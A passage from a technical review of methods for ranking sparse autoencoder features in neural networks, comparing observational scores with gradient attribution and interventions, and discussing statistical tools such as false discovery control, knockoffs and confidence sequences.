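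Accuracy is a coarse measure here, because the correct name can lose most of its 3.73 lead before the wrong name wins. The fifteen features also account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE, so the model may get the name from elsewhere. The correlation between a feature's selectivity and the strength of its effect on the output is more relevant to ranking. It was −0.56, so sorting these features by selectivity would have tended to put the weaker ones first. If the correlation covers just the fifteen features, its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so its size is very uncertain. The study also has a single author and covers only one task in one small model.

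Munigety then changed the content words, names and sentence forms in the prompts. The features' effects fell substantially, even where the features were active on the same occasions as before. Checking that the top features are still active on new prompts is therefore not enough to show that a ranking still holds there.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a test of which information helps to tell an effective feature from its lookalikes. In one example, two features both respond to the colour green. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. But when the model has to give green as a hexadecimal colour code, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

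They collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, with one effective feature per group, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group's features. The score is the rank of the effective feature, rescaled so that 0 means it always came first. Random ordering would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Rescaled rank |
|---|---|
| Text on which the feature is most active | 0.457 |
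| The same, plus the output words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Most active text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Examples of a feature's activity, the purely observational information, were barely better than random. Connections to later features helped more. These combine the network's weights with records of which features are active together, so they require access to the model but no intervention. With ten groups and no error bars, the differences are only suggestive, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like a preliminary result from a lab meeting. The groups are also hard by design, since every candidate looks right, whereas a whole dictionary would include many features that are easier to dismiss.

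### Observational and gradient scores on whole circuits

The evidence so far comes from individual features or small sets, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding whole circuits. Each method scores the connections between a model's components. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from the highest-scoring connections, patches everything outside them, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit reproduces. A method's error is the average gap between its circuits and the full model on this measure, so 0 is a perfect score.

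Information flow routes, one of the methods, is close to an observational score. It keeps a connection if the vector one component writes is very similar to the vector the next component reads, and it needs no gradients or patches. The table gives the average error over the 11 model-task combinations for which all four methods have results. The last column is for a small transformer with a known circuit for the name task, trained as in InterpBench.

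| Method | Average error (lower is better) | AUROC for the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gradient attribution (EAP) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Averaged gradients (EAP-IG, inputs) | 0.07 | 0.71 |

On the four language models, information flow routes beat random scores in nine of the 11 combinations, sometimes only barely, and both gradient methods did far better. On the small transformer, information flow routes did as well as the gradient methods. CircuitLasso also came close to averaged gradients on InterpBench. The two columns use different measures, but the contrast supports the suspicion that these specially trained networks are too easy for observational methods.

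Information flow routes is a limited stand-in for the other observational scores because it measures the similarity of vectors, not how activations vary with the output. Even interventions did not reliably perform best in this benchmark. Patching each connection separately gave the lowest error for the name task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but an error of 0.49 for the same task in the small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

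### Ranking features in robot policies

Testing what a feature does takes much more work in robotics, because the robot has to attempt its task many times with the feature changed. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To limit this work, they ranked SAE features by recorded activity and tested only the top few, mostly in simulation.

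The researchers compared three rankings. The simplest uses a feature's average activity over the whole task. The second uses its average activity around important moments, which they located automatically from the path of the robot's hand. The third, called event-aligned, favors features whose activity spikes or switches on or off at those moments, whatever its average level. As a baseline, they drew features at random from those that were active in at least one attempt and were not at the top of the three rankings.

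They then set the top features to zero one at a time, five in the model OpenVLA and three in each tested layer of another model, π0.5. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Part of the network | Success rate before | Event-aligned | Average near events | Average over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
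| π0.5, vision and language part, four layers | 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action part, four layers | 96% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The OpenVLA result is the clearest case here of an observational ranking that beats both random choice and simpler scores. Only 5% of the top event-aligned features were also at the top of the other two lists, so the timing of a feature's activity supplied information that its average level did not. However, three of the top five features caused almost the whole drop, so the result depends on very few features.

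The results for π0.5 are harder to use for comparing the rankings. In the vision and language part, removing any one feature made little difference, so there were almost no important features to find. In the action part, all three rankings found features whose removal nearly always made the robot fail, so the test cannot show which ranking is best. Removing these features did more harm than removing random ones, but part of that difference may come from the size of the edit. Setting a feature to zero changes the activations in proportion to how active the feature was, and some of the random features may have been active so rarely that removing them changed little.

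A ranking that works well for ablation may also be less useful for steering. Jin and colleagues amplified three ranked and three random features in each of two bowl-lifting tasks and looked for a change in how high the robot lifted the bowl. A ranked feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in one task, and a random feature raised it by 6.1 cm in the other, both without causing any failures. These results give no sign that the ranked features were better for steering, but the test included too few features to show that the ranking was useless for it.

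### When an observational ranking is worth having

If a researcher has the model and cares about the probability of a particular answer, the evidence favours gradient attribution. It ranked and predicted effects better in almost every comparison, and computing the gradients takes little time. Each analysis by Guo and colleagues took at most about two hours per model on large graphics processors. The case for an observational ranking is stronger where gradients are missing or measure the wrong thing.

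In one such case, an outside auditor might receive a model's stored activations and outputs but not its weights. Without the weights, the auditor can't run interventions, but can use the ranking to decide which tests to request from whoever runs the model. The held-out comparison suggests ranking features by FDFI or the difference in average activity, and avoiding raw regression coefficients.

Some outcomes also have no derivative, such as a person's verdict on a finished answer or whether a program passes its tests. Weighting the derivative of each sampled answer's log-probability by the verdict on that answer still gives an estimate of how a feature affects the average verdict, but the estimate is noisy and may need many judged answers. An observational score can use the same verdicts directly, but it can still be confounded. None of these studies compares gradients with observational scores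 on such an outcome.

The best practical reason to rank features by recorded activity is that it reduces the number of trials needed. About 2,600 features in the OpenVLA dictionary for layer 31 are ever active. At 100 attempts per feature, testing them all would take 260,000 attempts, while testing the top five would take 500. A gradient can still be computed for the robot's next movement, and ranking features by it would be a sensible alternative to event-aligned ranking. But that gradient can't show whether a small change in the movement will make the robot drop the bowl many steps later. Jin and colleagues did not include a gradient ranking among the four they compared, so it is unknown whether ranking by recorded activity would work better here.

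## From a ranking to a set of tests

An observational ranking can save a lot of effort, but a researcher still has to test whether it works for a particular model and behaviour, and has to plan that test before the first intervention.

### Separate prompts and a fixed plan

The researcher should rank the features on one set of prompts and intervene on another, because with thousands of candidates, some will score well by chance. If 16,384 features are unrelated to the output, the largest of their correlations over 500 prompts will typically be about 0.18. On new prompts, the same feature's correlation would fall back towards zero. Intervening on the original prompts can also make the ranking look better than it is, because a feature that happened to be unusually active on them has more activation for an ablation to remove. Prompts that share a template should all go into the same set, since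 near-duplicates in both sets would reproduce the same chance results.

The plan should fix the cut-off k, the outcome, the intervention and its strength, and what counts as a real effect. In an experiment by Asiaee, the result depended heavily on the intervention's strength. Asiaee cut one layer of a small digit classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped in unit values from other images. The smaller network gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A researcher who chose the swapping rate after seeing the results could report either figure.

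Information can also leak between the two sets in less obvious ways. Guo and colleagues kept their selection and evaluation prompts apart but used the evaluation prompts to set the size of the steering steps, so they treat their steering comparisons as descriptive.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 16,384 features are active on the test prompts and 100 of them have a real effect on the behaviour. Testing 200 features at random would find about 1.2 of those 100 on average (200 × 100/16,384). If a ranking has a precision of 20% among its top 200 features, testing those 200 would find 40. Random testing would need about 6,550 tests on average to find as many.

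Beating random choice is therefore easy. Random testing would produce five or more hits less than 1% of the time, so even a ranking with 3% precision would look impressive beside it. Gradient attribution is the baseline to beat, and in a fair comparison it gets its own 200 tests on the same prompts. It also helps to count the effective features that are on the observational list but not the gradient list.

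In practice, the researcher doesn't know that there are 100 effective features, and the 40 hits don't show how many the ranking missed. Testing a random sample of the unselected features can put an upper bound on that number. Suppose the researcher ablates 300 of the 16,184 unselected features and finds no effects. If a share s of the unselected features were effective, the probability of this result would be about (1 − s)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1% of the unselected features, or about 160 missed features.

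This bound is loose, because the 40 hits could be all the effective features or only a fifth of them. In the example, the ranking missed 60 effective features, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of these about a third of the time. Showing that the ranking missed no more than ten would take nearly 4,000 random tests, almost twenty times the original number. Gradient attribution is a quicker way to look for misses, but the features it picks are not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a bound. Any bound also applies only to the chosen intervention and to effects above the chosen minimum.

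### Controlling false discoveries

Each test is uncertain because it covers a limited number of prompts. If 160 of the 200 tested features have no effect and the researcher accepts every p-value below 0.05, about eight of the 160 will pass by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of such mistakes among the features reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

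p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q

and reports the first i features. With 200 tests and q = 0.1, reporting 40 features requires the 40th smallest p-value to be at most 0.02. The 160 ineffective features would produce about three p-values that small, or 8% of the 40. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Researchers can also apply the procedure to observational scores before any intervention, as Guo and colleagues did to select their FDFI candidates. It then controls false associations but can still pass features that don't cause the output. In the France example, feature A correlates with the output, so it will pass given enough prompts, even though steering it does nothing. FDFI's top-ranked feature for the prompt about Turkey also passed, although ablating it barely changed the answer.

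Model-X knockoffs control the same error rate without p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a fake copy of every feature without using the outcome. Exchanging any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged.
2. Predict the outcome from the real and fake features together.
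3. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute coefficient of the real feature minus that of its copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most q. Report the features with W ≥ t.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values come from such features.

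Like a regression on all the features, the method would tend to exclude feature A if the data included B, but it would also tend to exclude F₁ in the LiNGAM tutorial's model.

Enkhbayar started with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The outcome was whether the dataset labelled the sentence positive or negative. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. The guarantee is only approximate here because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, and SAE features are often exactly zero. One selected feature was active on just 5% of the sentences, whereas its Gaussian copy would almost never be zero.

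Failing a test doesn't show that a feature carries no task-relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry none. The study also didn't measure Pythia's output. The 129 features help predict a sentence's label, but Pythia may or may not use them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance and suggests adding interventions.

### Stopping a test early

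Giving every feature the same number of prompts wastes runs on features whose effects are soon obvious. But a researcher who repeats an ordinary significance test after each batch and stops at the first significant result will get too many false positives. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a feature with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Asiaee solves this with a confidence sequence, a range for the true average effect that the researcher updates after every intervention. With 95% probability, the true value lies inside all of these ranges, so the researcher can stop at any time. Each score must lie between 0 and 1. For patching, Asiaee uses the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs that the patch closes, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

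The tighter of Asiaee's two versions works like a series of bets. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n scores, the capital is

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where the Y's are the scores and each stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence sequence therefore rules out every m for which the capital has reached 20. If the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly.

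On the name task in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 attention heads recovered 97% of the gap on average. The betting version needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%. The simpler version, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,875.

These were whole circuits with large effects. Screening SAE features, most of which do nothing, would require two changes. First, the score has to keep its sign, for example by running from −1 to 1 before rescaling, because counting negative values as 0 turns noise around zero into a small positive average. Second, the researcher has to correct for testing many features. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% among the features, which for 200 features raises the required capital from 20 to 4,000.

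*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses a less strict correction called e-BH, which is based on e-values. An e-value, such as the gambler's capital, is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect. e-BH reports the i features with the largest e-values if each of those values is at least m/(iq), where m is the number of features tested. The guarantee holds for any dependence between features, which is useful when the researcher tests them all on the same prompts.

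Khera ablated 89 candidate SAE features on the name task in GPT-2 small and found six with an effect at q = 0.05. The e-BH rule required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data, but they test whether a feature helps predict the outcome, not whether ablating it has an effect. Khera's workshop poster covers one task in one small language model, plus a synthetic test with no false discoveries in ten runs.

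One set of tests can also both find effective features and estimate what the ranking missed. The researcher can draw half the test features from the top of the ranking and half at random from the whole dictionary. Asiaee's method then weights each result to correct for how often the scheme picks that feature, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect across the dictionary. The random half keeps every weight at 2 or below. But this approach may not save any tests, since in two small trials on the digit classifier, Asiaee's targeted sampling typically needed more tests than plain random sampling to reach a conclusion.

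All these guarantees concern sampling error. Asiaee points out that they don't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism the researcher cares about.

### Checking the ranking first

Some checks on the ranking don't require intervening in the language model. For a LiNGAM ranking, the researcher can fit LiNGAM on half of the ranking prompts and test whether the errors are independent on the other half. With 100 features and one output there are 5,050 pairs of errors, and about 250 would fail at the 5% level by chance, so this test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Passing the test doesn't show that the arrows are real, because the two same-layer features with a false arrow between them would also pass.

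Resampling shows how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts. The researcher draws many samples from the ranking prompts with replacement, ranks the features again each time, and records how often each one reaches the top k. Each draw should take a whole prompt, because tokens in the same prompt are not independent. A feature that reaches the top k in only half of the samples is there partly by chance. But a confounded score, like that of the copy M₂ in the mediation example, can still be stable across samples.

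The features themselves also depend on chance, because SAE training starts from random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

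The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. A researcher who can run only a few tests could reasonably test the stable features first. However, the unstable features from different runs spanned much the same subspace, so the network may use that subspace even if no single feature describes it. Testing those features as a group would be better than discarding them.

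*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) proposes a summary measure of how well the dictionaries from two runs match and reports a value of 0.80 for one type of SAE on language-model activations. *Understanding Language Models 2* treats consistency as necessary but "not a full causal guarantee". A feature can appear in every run and still have no effect on the behaviour in question.

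### An example from social science

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues rank SAE features before steering to produce texts for experiments on people. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know what makes a comment at a council meeting seem civil. Steering could produce replies that differ in one property, such as how insulting they are, and people could rate them.

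They started with three sets of labelled texts, including civil and uncivil comments from council meetings in California. For each of three language models, they narrowed down the SAE features in four steps:

1. Remove features that never vary, that are active too often, or whose published descriptions mention things like punctuation or code.
2. Standardize the remaining features and keep the k whose average activity differs most between the two labels, with k between 16 and 256.
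3. Predict the label from these features with an l1-penalised regression. Repeat the fit with different settings and rank each feature by its median position.
4. Read the descriptions of the features near the top and choose those that suit the research question.

Features that rank well in many fits get a better median position, so using the median is a limited check on stability. Feldman and colleagues then steered with three features per layer, testing each on 300 texts at 25 strengths. This produced more than 600,000 replies in total, and the 7,500 needed per feature are far too many to repeat for a whole dictionary.

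Each feature's score was a measure of how steadily the replies moved towards its direction as the steering strength increased, multiplied by a language model's rating of how coherent the replies were. Middle layers scored highest. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, the average was 4.2 for layer 20, compared with 1.2 for layer 9 and 2.3 for layer 31. The score comes from steered text, so it is a test result and not part of the observational ranking.

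Steering can work and still change more than the researcher intended. In one example, a resident supported a ban on leaf blowers, and the model's unsteered reply agreed. With moderate steering on a feature for insults, the reply politely opposed the ban. With stronger steering, it became insulting. If people rated these replies differently, the reply's position could be a cause as well as its tone. Feldman and colleagues correct for such side effects by controlling for other properties of the text, after removing information about the treatment from those properties. They tested this correction on simulated outcomes, not on ratings from people.

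Feldman and colleagues did not set out to evaluate the ranking, and their results can't show how good it was. They steered only with features they had chosen by hand, included no random features for comparison, and took the texts from the same datasets they had used for ranking. To test the ranking fairly, a researcher could take the first ten features without reading their descriptions and draw another ten at random from those that passed the filters. The researcher would steer with each of the twenty on comments kept out of the ranking, and ask people who don't know which feature was used to rate the replies for civility. With 300 comments and two strengths per feature, the test would need 12,000 replies.
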